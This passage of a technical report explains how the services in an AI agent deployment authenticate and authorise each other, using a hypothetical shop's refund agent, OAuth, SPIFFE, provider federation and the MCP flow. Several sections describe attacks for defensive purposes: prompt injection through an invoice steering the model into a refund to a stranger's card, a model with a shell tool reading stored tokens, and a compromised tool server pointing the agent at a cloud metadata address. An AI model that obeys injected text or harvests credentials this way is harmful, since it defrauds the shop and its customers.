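# Authentication and authorisation between the services of an AI agent deployment

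## The services in an agent deployment and how they prove who they are

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on the model's output through tools. The model usually runs on another company's computers and is reached through a network address called a model endpoint. The tools run as separate services, called tool servers, which query databases, send messages or pay out money. A deployment may also have a classifier, which labels or scores content or a proposed action, and an approval service, which submits a proposed action to a person or checks it against a rule, then records the decision. All of these services receive requests over a network, so each needs to establish who is calling (authentication) and decide whether to allow the request (authorisation).

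*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's basic cycle. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The agent sends the model the available context: the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the results of earlier calls. The model returns output that helps the agent select a tool. The agent calls the tool, adds the result to the context and repeats the cycle until the model or the program's logic ends the task. The draft treats tools, services and resources all as endpoints, so a classifier or an approval service would count as another endpoint that the agent calls.

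### One refund, hop by hop

A signed-in customer of a hypothetical online shop writes in the support chat that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a £240 refund on order 8812. The agent sends her message to a model gateway, a proxy between the shop's programs and the model provider that holds the provider's key. The gateway attaches the key and forwards the request. The model returns a proposed tool call with an order number, an amount and the card that should receive the money.

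The agent passes this proposal to a classifier, which labels it routine. The shop wants a person to look at anything over £100, so the agent also sends the proposal to the approval service, where a member of staff reads it and clicks "approve". The agent waits for this approval before calling the refunds tool server, which calls an outside payment provider. The provider moves the money, and its confirmation goes back to the agent and the customer.

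Every hop can fail in two directions, because the wrong party can ask and the wrong party can answer.

| Hop | What a false caller could cause | What a false answer could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to agent | A stranger reads the customer's orders or claims her refund | The customer believes in a refund that never happened |
| Agent to model gateway | An outsider uses the model at the shop's expense | The agent receives a tool call that no model produced, and an impostor collects the prompt |
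| Gateway to model provider | Anyone with the provider's key spends the shop's credit | Every agent behind the gateway acts on forged output |
| Agent to classifier | An attacker tries wordings until one passes | A suspicious refund gets a "routine" label |
| Agent to approval service | Staff see invented requests, or so many that they stop reading | The agent treats a refund that nobody saw as approved |
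| Agent to refunds server | The shop pays out money on a stranger's request | The agent receives "failed" after a successful refund, tries again and pays twice |
| Refunds server to payment provider | A thief refunds any payment from the shop's account | The shop closes the case and the customer gets nothing |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. An approval service may authenticate the agent correctly, but the shop is still unprotected if the agent accepts "approved" from any machine that answers at the service's address.

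### Keys, tokens and certificates

The simplest credential is an API key, a long random string that a service issues once and the caller sends with every request. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agent identity. The string is not cryptographically tied to the program that holds it, conveys no identity, usually lasts a long time, and is hard for operators to replace. If four of the shop's programs share one key, the refunds server's log cannot show which of them requested a refund.

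An API key is one kind of bearer token. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use as fully as any other, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. An issuer can make a bearer token much safer than a static API key by limiting what it permits and letting it expire within minutes, but anyone who steals it can still use it until it expires.

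A key-bound token (called "sender-constrained" in the OAuth documents) works only with a matching private key, so someone who copies only the token from a log file cannot use it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies one way to build it. The client, here the agent, holds a private key and its matching public key. When it requests a token, it attaches a short proof signed with the private key, and the issuer binds the token to the public key. Each later request carries the token and a fresh proof, which contains the HTTP method, the target address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The refunds server verifies the signature, checks that the key in the proof is the one bound to the token, and refuses the request if anything fails to match.

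The proof covers the HTTP method and the address but not the body of the request, which contains the order number and the refund amount. Fett and colleagues rely on TLS, the encryption layer beneath HTTPS, to protect the integrity of the message. The key also doesn't help when an attacker's code runs inside the client, because that code can have the client sign new proofs. For web browsers, they say there is most likely no feasible defence against this at the level of tokens, and they treat it as out of scope.

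Many tokens share a common format, which Jones (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, set out: a short list of named fields, called claims, which the issuer can sign so that the receiver can detect any change. The issuer, subject, audience and expiry fields come from that standard. Access tokens add a scope, meaning the set of actions that the token permits, and an identifier for the client program. A token for the refund might look like this:

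| Field | Value | What the refunds server should check |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | The shop's authorization server | The signature verifies with a key of an issuer that the server trusts |
| Subject (`sub`) | Customer 5531 | Order 8812 belongs to this customer |
| Client (`client_id`) | Support agent | This program may request refunds |
| Audience (`aud`) | Refunds server | The issuer meant the token for this server and no other |
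| Scope (`scope`) | `refunds:create` | The permitted actions include the requested one |
| Expiry (`exp`) | Five minutes after issue | That time has not passed |

The token does not include the refund amount of £240. A caller could use the same token to request £2,400, or a refund on another of the customer's orders, and pass every check in the table that does not concern the order itself. Kasselman and colleagues describe this danger for tokens that services pass to each other internally, where an attacker could find a token in a log or crash dump and use it to start a new transaction for a larger amount.

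A client has to show its token to each server it calls, so a malicious or compromised server could replay the token elsewhere. The audience field guards against this. A token meant only for the refunds server is useless at the order database, provided that the database checks the field. Fett and colleagues report that many deployments have found audience restriction too cumbersome to use. They regard key binding as the more robust and straightforward protection against such replay, but a deployment can use both.

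Certificates work a layer below tokens. When a program opens an HTTPS connection, the server presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, which lets the agent detect a false approval service. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate, so each side authenticates the other before the client sends any request. Workload identity systems, which issue identities to running programs rather than people, can supply these certificates automatically and renew them often. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, specifies how an issuer can also bind a token to the client's certificate.

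Mutual TLS proves only who is at the other end of one connection. Proxies, gateways and load balancers often end the encrypted connection and open a new one, and Kasselman and colleagues point out that this breaks the continuity of identity from end to end. In the refund, the model provider can verify from the connection that the shop's gateway is calling, but not which of the shop's programs wrote the prompt.

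### Who issues the tokens

Most proposals for agents build on OAuth, which was created so that people could let one service fetch their data from another without giving it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with sharing passwords. The service receiving the password stored it, typically in clear text, and gained far more access than it needed. The owner could not revoke one service's access without revoking access for all of them.

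OAuth replaces the shared password with a token and defines four roles. The resource owner can grant access to a protected resource. The client is the application that makes requests with the owner's authorisation. The authorization server issues access tokens, and the resource server hosts the protected resource and accepts requests that carry a valid token. In the shop, the agent is the client, the refunds server is the resource server, and the shop's sign-in system is the authorization server.

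The resource owner is harder to identify. The customer can grant access to her order history, but the £240 belongs to the shop until the refund goes through, so the shop's policy, not her consent, has to authorise the payment. At the next hop, the refunds server becomes the client, the payment provider runs the resource server, and the shop owns the resource, which is its merchant account.

The client usually sends the owner to the authorization server, where she signs in and consents, so the client never handles her password. The authorization server returns a temporary code. The client authenticates itself, exchanges the code for an access token and presents the token to the resource server. A client that acts on its own behalf obtains a token with its own credentials, without involving the owner. Tool servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting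 agents to tools, use an authorisation flow built on this exchange.

Hardt and colleagues explain that under this arrangement the authorization server evaluates the policy once, when it creates the token, and the resource server then only has to validate the token. This saves a great deal of coordination, but a token can remain valid after the policy behind it changes. If the shop withdraws the agent's right to issue refunds at noon, a self-contained token issued at 11:58 may keep working until it expires. The resource server must also enforce the token's limits, so a narrow scope has no effect if the refunds server never reads the scope field. Hardt and colleagues also stress that OAuth is an authorisation protocol and lacks the parts needed to authenticate users, for which they point to OpenID Connect, a sign-in protocol built on top of it. A valid token shows only that access was granted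 in the past, so it can't confirm that the customer is in the chat now.

### The confused deputy

A service can authenticate its caller correctly and still do harm on that caller's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic account, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there could write debugging output to any file that the user named. The operators had also given it permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep statistics there, and that directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the place for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

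Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and authorise their holder to use it. A user without authority over the billing file would then have had no capability for it to pass to the compiler.

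The refunds server is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose a different customer, signed in under his own name, asks the agent to refund order 8812 to his card. The refunds server authenticates its caller as the support agent, which may request refunds. The payment provider authenticates its caller as the refunds server, whose credential can refund any of the shop's payments. The wrong person receives £240 even though both services identified their callers correctly.

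To prevent this, the refunds server has to compare the owner of the order with the customer the request is made for. It should take that customer's identity from the signed subject field. If the model supplies the identity as an ordinary argument, the comparison offers little protection, because text in the chat may have determined the argument. The call to the payment provider needs authority too, and a careless developer might forward the token that the refunds server received. Kasselman and colleagues call this an anti-pattern because it increases the risk of credential theft and of attacks that spread from one service to the next. They recommend token exchange, in which a service exchanges the token it received for a new one meant for the next service. For calls inside a service, they also describe transaction tokens, which fix details such as the amount. A token valid only for £240 on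 order 8812 would be close to Hardy's capability.

### What agents change

Ordinary programs can also be confused deputies, but agents make the problem harder because the model chooses the calls. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, contrasts agents with conventional software, where a click or a completed form clearly records what the user wanted. An agent is not deterministic, and it has to infer the request from loose text, a forwarded email or a photograph of an invoice. In the chat, the model extracts the number "8812" from whatever the customer wrote, whereas on a refund form she would have typed it herself.

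Text from outside can influence that choice. A supplier's email, a product review or a note in the delivery field may contain a sentence written to steer the model, which is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which hostile input to a website runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next token (here a fragment of text, not a credential) and enforces no such boundary inside a prompt. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the flaw. The article advises using safeguards that do not depend on a model to limit what the system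 can do. One simple rule is that a model reading a party's text should have no more privileges than that party has.

One agent process often acts for many users. If the shop's agent calls the refunds server under its own identity alone, requests for five hundred customers look alike. South recommends delegation instead of impersonation. The token then identifies both the user who granted authority and the agent using it, so the server can check and log both. This works for one customer at a time, but it does not determine what the agent may reveal when several people share its output. In South's example, a finance chief's agent answers questions in a group channel and reveals salaries that only the finance chief may see. OAuth lets software act with part of one person's permissions, but there is no standard way to compute what everyone in the channel may see.

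Authenticating the agent therefore does not show that anyone intended the action. Suppose a line hidden in an attached invoice leads the model to propose a £240 refund to a stranger's card. The agent is the genuine program. It opens a mutual TLS connection with its genuine certificate, presents an unexpired token with the right audience and scope, and signs a valid proof. Kasselman and colleagues require that the model never have access to credentials, which stops an injected instruction from extracting them. But the agent attaches those credentials to the calls the model selects, so the attacker does not need to steal them. Their draft also leaves out of scope the step that turns a task stated in ordinary language into a list of required permissions, and the permissions chosen at that step can differ from what was intended.

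Authentication is still useful because it excludes every caller other than the agent, identifies the caller in the log for investigators, and lets the shop revoke one program's access without affecting the others. South judges that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent acts promptly for a user within one organisation, and less well across organisations, over long delays or for several users at once. The shop's refund mostly fits the first case, although the calls to the model provider and the payment provider both leave the organisation.

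Specifications state what services should check, but finding out what they actually check takes several kinds of evidence. Internet scans can count the endpoints and tool servers that respond without authentication, but they miss everything on private networks and often cannot distinguish test machines from production systems. Code analysis shows whether a program contains a check, though not whether its operator has switched it on. A live test, such as presenting a token with the wrong audience, shows whether one server enforces the check, but is little guide to untested servers. Counts of exposed credentials give a lower bound on how many are stored carelessly, while surveys record what organisations say they do. A vulnerability report proves that a particular failure is possible, but not how common it is. Experiments on defences measure how many attacks a safeguard stops under stated conditions,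 though an attacker who has studied the safeguard may succeed more often than those in the experiment.

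## Specifications for agent identity and calls to model endpoints

Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running program that does some job. Their draft combines existing standards for identifying workloads and granting them access instead of defining new protocols. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by one of the draft's authors, complains that each new proposal for agent identity reinvented token formats and credential lifecycles, and calls this an "assembly gap" rather than a gap in the standards. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, by the Huawei engineers Ni and Liu (2026), had also proposed applying workload standards to agents.

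By September 2026 the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. The group's version is named after the draft's central model, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). It is still a draft, and the July 2026 revision, the last before adoption, has only informational status.

Two participants questioned the premise, according to the IETF's *WIMSE IETF 126 Meeting Notes* from July 2026. One objected that the draft conflates definitions. The other doubted that all agents are workloads and asked whether a program with only a client ID and a secret counts as one. Yaron Sheffer, who supports the draft, wrote in a June review that a company can inspect and identify the programs it builds and runs but has much less control over an agent it rents from a vendor. Bu's 2026 message *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*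 reproduces the review. The refund agent fits the model as long as the shop runs it.

AIMS divides the work into layers, each of which depends on those above it in this table:

| Layer | What the draft asks for | Example from the refund deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Exactly one URI per agent, which stays the same for the life of the identity | `spiffe://shop.example/support/refund-agent` |
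| Credential | Cryptographic evidence that the agent controls the identifier, with an expiry time | A certificate valid for one hour |
| Provisioning | Issue and renewal while the program runs, after checks on the program and its surroundings | A service on the agent's machine checks the agent and obtains the certificate |
| Authentication | Use of the credential on a connection or a request | The agent presents its certificate to the refunds server |
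| Authorisation | OAuth tokens that name the agent and any user it acts for | A token with the support agent as client and customer 5531 as subject |
| Monitoring | Audit records, and a prompt response when access changes | The refunds server drops the agent's tokens when the shop withdraws its rights |

Policy and compliance apply to every layer, and Kasselman and colleagues leave the details to each deployment. Sheffer disputes this for systems that span several organisations, since these may need a common policy language to work together.

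Sheffer's main complaint is about the boundary between identity and OAuth. In an ordinary call between two workloads, the receiving service uses the caller's verified identity to allow or refuse the request, without an authorization server. He suggests making this the baseline within one trust domain, meaning the systems that accept the same identity authority, and adding OAuth only when a call has to carry authority delegated by someone else. Under his proposal, the refund agent needs only a verified identity to call the shop's classifier, but its call to the refunds server also needs a token to identify the customer the refund is for. The July revision does not distinguish between these two kinds of call.

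### How a running program gets its identity

A program needs a credential to prove its identity, but any secret that the operator ships with the program to obtain that credential can itself leak. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE), which Kasselman and colleagues describe as widely deployed and mature, removes the need for a starting secret. A SPIFFE system instead checks facts about the program that the surrounding platform can observe. For the refund agent, the sequence could run like this:

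1. The shop's operators write a rule in advance. A program that runs under the `refund-agent` account, from an approved software image, may receive the identifier in the table.
2. The agent starts with no credential and asks a provisioning service on the same machine for its identity.
3. The provisioning service does not rely on anything the agent claims about itself. It finds out from the operating system which process made the request, and from the software that manages the machines which account and image that process uses.
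4. If these facts match the rule, the shop's identity authority signs a certificate that ties the identifier to a new public key. The certificate expires after an hour.
5. The agent uses the matching private key to authenticate itself to other services.
6. Before the hour ends, the provisioning service repeats the checks and supplies a new key and certificate. If the operators have deleted the rule, renewal fails and the agent's identity lapses when the old certificate expires.

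Kasselman and colleagues call the checks in step 3 posture assessment. A low-risk program might need to pass only one, while a riskier one might need several, including evidence from secure hardware. The identity is only as specific as the facts used to establish it. In a guide for programs on Oracle's cloud, OpenAI warns that a program using the standard sign-in method takes on the identity of the machine it runs on, so a rule that accepts this identity authorises every program on that machine. If the refund agent shared a machine with a product-search service, either could pose as the other.

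An attacker who takes over the agent five minutes after renewal keeps a valid certificate for the remaining 55 minutes. If the intrusion does not change the account or the image, the agent will pass the next check too. Sheffer suggests attaching fresh evidence about the program's state to individual messages in high-risk settings. Participants at the July meeting discussed a proposal to carry such evidence in HTTP headers, but one objected that the evidence has to be tied to the session and pointed to a known vulnerability.

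An operator can remove an agent by not renewing its credential, which removes much of the need for revocation. Sheffer nevertheless asked for an explicit phase for removing credentials, and for a rule on how long to keep a retired agent's identifier on record, since an investigator may need to look it up months later. The July revision still describes only first issue and renewal.

SPIFFE can supply identities in three formats: the certificate in the example, a workload identity token, and a JWT-SVID. The workload identity token is signed, names the agent's public key, and needs a separate proof made with the private key. The JWT-SVID is a signed bearer token, which is weaker, but the shop cannot avoid it everywhere because the model providers that accept SPIFFE identities mostly accept them in this format.

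### Mutual TLS and signed requests

Inside the shop's network, mutual TLS is the simplest way to use the new certificate, because software that manages traffic between services can handle it without changes to either program. If the shop puts a load balancer in front of the refunds server, however, the server receives the load balancer's certificate instead of the agent's and has to rely on the load balancer to identify the sender.

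A signed request avoids this because the proof is part of the request and stays with it when the connection changes. WIMSE defines two kinds of signed request. In one, the agent sends its identity token with a workload proof token, a short-lived token that it signs with its private key. The proof token names the intended receiver and contains an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the identity token. It can also include hashes of other tokens, so that an attacker cannot combine the proof with a different authorisation. The format does not depend on HTTP, so a service could also use it for messages in a queue.

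The other kind uses HTTP message signatures, with which the agent signs parts of the request, including the method, the path, the identity token and a digest of the body. If a compromised load balancer changed a refund from £240 to £2,400, the digest would no longer match and the refunds server would reject the request. Mutual TLS would not detect the change, because the load balancer handles the decrypted request. The DPoP proofs described earlier would not detect it either, because they do not cover the body.

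Proxies also rewrite addresses for legitimate reasons, which can invalidate a signature that covers the original address. The working group's solution names the intended receiver in a separate signature parameter. At the July meeting, Sheffer also presented a way to tie a response to its request. The caller includes a one-time value in the request, and the service copies it into its signed response. An attacker who recorded the approval service's "approved" for a £15 refund could then not replay it as the response for the £240 refund. Signed responses are optional, however, and another participant asked whether an attacker could remove the signature. Sheffer answered that this depends on configuration, so the shop would have to set the agent to refuse unsigned approvals.

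A signed request is not tied to the connection that carries it, so an attacker who copies one can try to send it again. Kasselman and colleagues recommend giving each request a short lifetime, a named receiver and an identifier that the receiver checks for repeats. The refunds server therefore has to store the identifiers it has already received, which mutual TLS does not require. The shop can use mutual TLS to encrypt each connection and a signature to carry the agent's identity through the load balancer.

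Both methods for signing requests, HTTP signatures and proof tokens, are unfinished. The IETF's *Welcome and Chair Updates* (2026) shows that the underlying credential formats were in last call, the final round of working-group review, in July. The IETF's mailing-list archive (2026) shows that HTTP signatures had reached the same stage by September, while proof tokens were still under revision.

### Static keys, and credentials the model must not see

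A static API key conveys no identity, and because it never comes up for renewal, the operator has no regular occasion to recheck the program. Kasselman and colleagues also object to the long-lived client secrets that many programs use to obtain OAuth tokens, and want agents to authenticate to the authorization server with their workload credentials instead. Where an older service accepts only its own kind of credential, the agent may exchange its workload credential for one of that kind.

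Model providers still offer static keys for convenience. Anthropic's *Authentication* recommends them for local development, prototypes, scripts and servers whose operators control how secrets are stored. It recommends federated identity for production on cloud platforms. The risk is that a prototype goes into production with its original key.

Even a short-lived credential is dangerous if the model can read it. Sheffer's June review asked for the rule that keeps credentials from the model, and the July revision applies it to both the agent's own credentials and any that its tools need. To implement this, Bu proposes that the model's side of the agent send a narrow request to a separate component, which would hold the keys, apply its own policy and be able to refuse. For the refund agent, the model would output only an order number, an amount and a destination, and the component would add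 the token.

A model with a shell tool could find credentials that were kept out of its prompt, for example by printing a token file stored in the same environment or searching the environment variables for a key. Anthropic's *Federated cloud access* describes a stricter separation for Claude Tag, an agent that works in Slack channels. The agent runs in a sandbox, and its outgoing requests pass through a proxy. The proxy matches each request's destination to a connection that an administrator has approved, obtains a credential and attaches it to the request. Neither the model nor the sandbox receives the credential, so commands run in the sandbox cannot print it.

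### The refund agent's call to the model

The refund agent needs a credential to call the model, and the shop can supply one in three ways. In the simplest, the agent holds the provider's API key and sends it with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use the model from anywhere at the shop's expense until the shop notices and revokes it. If other programs share the key, revoking it cuts them off too.

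With a gateway, the shop can issue a separate key to each program and keep the provider's key to itself. A thief who steals the refund agent's gateway key can do only what the gateway allows that agent to do, which might be to call one model up to a daily spending limit. If the gateway accepts connections only from the shop's network, the thief also needs access to that network. The stolen key works until the shop revokes it, which the shop can do without disturbing other programs. The gateway also becomes a more valuable target, because it holds the provider key that serves every program.

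Federated workload identity replaces the stored key with an exchange. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* asks the customer to configure three things. An issuer is an identity system whose signatures Anthropic should trust. A service account is an identity inside the customer's Anthropic organisation, without a password. A federation rule links the two by specifying which tokens from the issuer may act as which service account. The refund agent's call then works as follows:

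1. The shop's identity system gives the agent a signed identity token that names it in the subject field.
2. The agent sends this token to Anthropic, together with the identifier of the rule that it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against the issuer's public keys and compares the token's fields with the rule.
4. Anthropic returns an access token for the service account, which the agent sends with each model request.
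5. Anthropic's software library repeats the exchange shortly before the access token expires.

A thief can attack this arrangement at more than one point, so the loss depends on what the thief takes:

| What the thief takes | What it allows | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Provider key held by the agent | Every model call that the key permits, from anywhere | Until the shop revokes it |
| Agent's key to the gateway | The calls that the gateway allows this agent | Until the shop revokes it |
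| Provider key held by the gateway | Every call that the gateway itself can make | Until the shop revokes it |
| Federated access token | Every call that the service account may make | Until it expires, after an hour by default at Anthropic |
| Identity token used in the exchange | A new access token | Until the identity token expires, plus the life of the access token |
| Control of the running agent | A continuing supply of new tokens | Until the shop removes the intruder |

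Federation limits how long a stolen credential works, but it does not automatically limit what the credential can do. By default, Anthropic gives a federated token the same access as an API key for the same workspace (a subdivision of the customer's account). An administrator can set the token's lifetime from 60 seconds to 24 hours.

An access token from Anthropic can also outlive the identity token exchanged for it. Anthropic sets the access token's lifetime to the rule's limit or twice the time remaining on the identity token, whichever is shorter, with a minimum of 60 seconds. Suppose the shop stops issuing identity tokens to the agent just after issuing one that lasts an hour. A thief who steals that token can wait 30 minutes and then exchange it for an access token that lasts a full hour, so access ends 90 minutes after the shop acted. Defakto's *Tutorial* on OpenAI federation describes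 a tighter limit, under which an OpenAI access token never outlives the identity token, so access in the same situation would end within an hour.

Defakto, which sells workload identity systems, notes in its *Tutorial* on Anthropic's version that Anthropic can also refuse a SPIFFE identity token it has already exchanged once. This prevents a thief who finds a used token in a log from exchanging it, but a thief who intercepts the token before the agent uses it can still do so.

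### Which providers accept federated identity

Anthropic accepts identity tokens from the large cloud platforms, Kubernetes, GitHub Actions, Okta, SPIFFE systems and other issuers that follow the OpenID Connect standard. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes support for much the same range, plus certificates. A program with a trusted certificate can exchange it for a short-lived token, then send both the token and an accepted certificate with its requests to the model endpoint. A thief who copies only the token cannot use it there. OpenAI also offers federation, in beta, for its coding agent, Codex.

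Google Cloud advises creating a long-lived service account key for a program that runs outside its cloud only when the program's identity system does not support federation. For its Vertex AI model service, Google Cloud recommended API keys for testing and, for production, credentials that Google's software finds in the program's environment. CrewAI, which runs agents for other companies, uses federation to reach Vertex AI without storing Google credentials. Its platform signs a short-lived token for the customer's organisation, and the running agent exchanges that token with Google.

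Some gateways have adopted the approach too. agentgateway's *Google Cloud* guide shows a gateway authenticating to Vertex AI with the identity that Google attaches to the running program, so the gateway's configuration contains no provider key to steal. OpenRouter's *Workload identity federation* describes a hosted gateway where a program can exchange an identity token for an access token that lasts at most 15 minutes. The access token acts as an existing OpenRouter API key, so a thief could do whatever that key allows.

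Anthropic uses an OAuth method that presents a signed token as a grant, while OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* specifies a different method, token exchange. The WIMSE chairs summarised the pattern as "I have a JWT, I want an access token" and asked whether the group should standardise it. Until there is a standard, an organisation that uses two model providers has to configure and test two sets of rules.

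If one of those rules is too loose, it can admit the wrong program. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that accepts any identity whose name begins with that of a certain code repository. This rule matches every branch, including experimental ones, so OpenAI adds a second condition that restricts access to the main branch. The shop's safest rule would match only the refund agent's full identifier.

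Federation also moves trust to the customer's identity system, and Anthropic warns that the arrangement is only as strong as that system. WSO2's *Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API* describes calls without static API keys, but its agent still signs in to WSO2's identity server with an ID and a secret. Anyone who copied that secret could keep obtaining new tokens. Systems that identify programs by observing them, such as SPIFFE, have no such secret to copy.

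An old API key can also undo a migration to federation without anyone noticing. Anthropic's software checks for a key in the environment before it tries federation, so the agent keeps using a forgotten key. OpenAI's Codex does the reverse and uses federation if either of the federation settings is present. Anthropic advises customers to set up federation alongside the key, remove the key from every place that supplies it, confirm that the program has switched, and then revoke the key. If the shop doesn't revoke the key, any stolen copy will still work.

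Short token lifetimes make the agent depend on more services being available. Anthropic's library first tries to renew a token two minutes before it expires, and raises an error if it still has no new token 30 seconds before expiry. If the shop's identity system were down for those 90 seconds, the refund agent would be unable to call the model, whereas an agent with a static key would keep working.

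### Audit records and revocation

An identity for each agent also makes useful records possible. Kasselman and colleagues require records that reveal any tampering and let an investigator reconstruct what an agent did and under whose authority. For the £240 refund, the minimum they specify would look something like this:

| Required information | Refund record |
|---|---|
| Agent identifier | `spiffe://shop.example/support/refund-agent` |
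| User or system the agent acted for | Customer 5531 |
| Tool or resource | Refunds server |
| Action and decision | Create refund, allowed |
| Time and an identifier shared across services | 14:02:10, transaction 7f31 |
| State of the program or risk level that influenced the decision | Approved software image |
| Any later revocation or other remedy, and its cause | None |

With a shared API key, the shop could not fill in the first row. Even a complete record could omit the member of staff who approved the refund and the text that led the model to propose it. An investigator would need the approval service and the agent to record those under the same transaction identifier. The logs should contain identifiers or hashes of tokens, not the tokens themselves.

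The draft also addresses the delay between withdrawing an agent's rights and the expiry of its tokens. Services may, but need not, subscribe to notices in a standard format, the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, which report events such as a revoked session or a suspected stolen token. A service that receives a notice must stop using the cached decisions and tokens affected by it. In the earlier example of rights withdrawn at noon, a subscribed refunds server could reject the token from 11:58 as soon as it received the notice.

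Kasselman and colleagues also require that human approval result in a grant from the authorization server, because a click in the agent's own interface is not sufficient authorisation.

### Many agents behind one credential

Some companies rent a platform on which staff can create an agent for each chat channel, code repository or project. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) explains why these agents tend to share a credential. The person who creates an agent usually has no right to issue credentials for the services it will use. The administrator who can issue them cannot attend to every new agent, so the company issues one credential for the whole installation.

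Suppose the shop rents such a platform, and a team leader creates an agent that compares each day's refunds with the accounts. The agent calls the accounting service with a key that the finance administrator issued to the platform months ago, which 40 other agents also use. If one of these agents deletes a ledger entry, the accounting service's log shows only that the platform did it.

Carleton, who works at Anthropic, proposes that the platform vouch for each agent separately. The draft dates from August 2026, is explicitly exploratory and does not describe a shipped product or a company plan. It extends AIMS, and for the shop it would work as follows:

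1. The finance administrator tells the accounting service's authorization server, once, to trust the issuer that the platform operates for this shop. No secret changes hands, because the server fetches the issuer's public keys itself. The administrator also decides which properties of an agent, such as its group or role, lead to which permissions.
2. The team leader creates the agent on the platform without contacting the accounting service or the administrator.
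3. When the agent first needs access, the platform signs a statement, called an assertion, with the agent's identifier and properties. In Carleton's example, an assertion is valid for five minutes.
4. The authorization server checks the signature and accepts the agent, although it has never seen that identifier before. It issues a short-lived access token.
5. The accounting service applies the administrator's permissions and records the identifier of the agent that made the request.

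Anyone reading the log can now tell the reconciliation agent from the other 40. For this to remain true, Carleton requires that an agent's identifier never change and that the platform never give it to another agent. If someone renames the agent "Finance Director", its identifier and permissions stay the same. An accounting service that already uses OAuth would have to change only the part of its authorization server that issues tokens.

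Carleton also requires a separate issuer for each customer. Like the proposal, Claude Tag gives each agent a signed token with its own identifier. The token lasts ten minutes, and all customers' tokens come from the same issuer. Anthropic therefore warns that a token from another organisation can pass the checks on signature, issuer, audience and expiry, so each customer must also check that the subject field names its own organisation. Under Carleton's rule, the issuer would identify the customer, so forgetting the subject check could not let in another company's agents.

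The proposal has large gaps, some of which Carleton marks as unfinished. The assertion is a bearer credential, and in the simplest version the authorization server does not authenticate the party that presents it. A thief who copies the assertion within its five-minute lifetime can exchange it for an access token and appear in the accounting log as the reconciliation agent, which would defeat the purpose of the scheme. Carleton mentions two possible remedies. The server could issue key-bound access tokens, or each running agent could hold a key and sign a proof when it presents the assertion.

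The platform is a bigger risk than any single assertion. Someone who controlled its signing key could invent an agent with any role and gain the permissions the administrator had attached to that role. Even without the key, a staff member who could choose an agent's properties might give it more access than the administrator intended. Carleton's list of security questions still to be written up includes the platform's position as the root of trust and the acceptance of unknown agents.

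To retire an agent, the platform stops signing assertions for it. An assertion issued just before that point could still produce an access token five minutes later, and if that token lasted an hour, access would continue for up to 65 minutes. The authorization server receives no message that the agent has been retired, so it can't distinguish a retired agent from an idle one. The agent's documents and records also need a new owner, but Carleton leaves that to other work.

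The scheme covers only agents that act on their own behalf, such as the one that reconciles the accounts. The refund agent acts for a customer, so its token has to identify both the agent and the customer. The draft leaves tokens of this kind to future documents.

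## Specifications for access to tool servers

The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorisation specification sets out the OAuth flow by which the refund agent gets its token for the refunds server. The flow begins with a refused request.

Suppose the refunds server's address is `https://refunds.shop.example/mcp` and the shop's authorization server is at `https://login.shop.example`. The first refund request in a chat would go as follows:

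1. The agent calls the refund tool without a token. The refunds server replies with HTTP status 401, which means that the call needs authorisation. A header in the reply gives the address of a metadata document and the scope that the call requires, `refunds:create`.
2. The agent fetches the metadata document, which names `https://login.shop.example` as the authorization server for refunds.
3. The agent fetches the authorization server's own metadata, which contains its sign-in and token addresses. The agent records the server's issuer identifier, the name that will appear in its tokens.
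4. The agent looks up or obtains a client ID, which tells the authorization server which program is asking.
5. The agent generates a random secret and sends the customer's browser to the sign-in page. The request includes a hash of the secret, the scope, and a `resource` parameter with the refunds server's address.
6. The customer signs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends her browser back to the agent with a temporary code and its issuer identifier.
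7. The agent compares this identifier with the one it recorded. If they match, it sends the code, the secret and the `resource` parameter to the token address and receives an access token.
8. The agent repeats its call with the token. The refunds server checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for it, and then considers the refund.

### Finding the authorization server

The agent relies on addresses that the tool server supplies, so a malicious server can misdirect the agent's requests. Suppose an attacker has taken over a courier's parcel-tracking server that the agent also uses. The attacker could give `http://169.254.169.254/` as the address of the metadata document. Many cloud machines can read their own credentials at that address. The agent would send the request from inside the shop's network, where the attacker has no access, and an error message might reveal part of the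 response.

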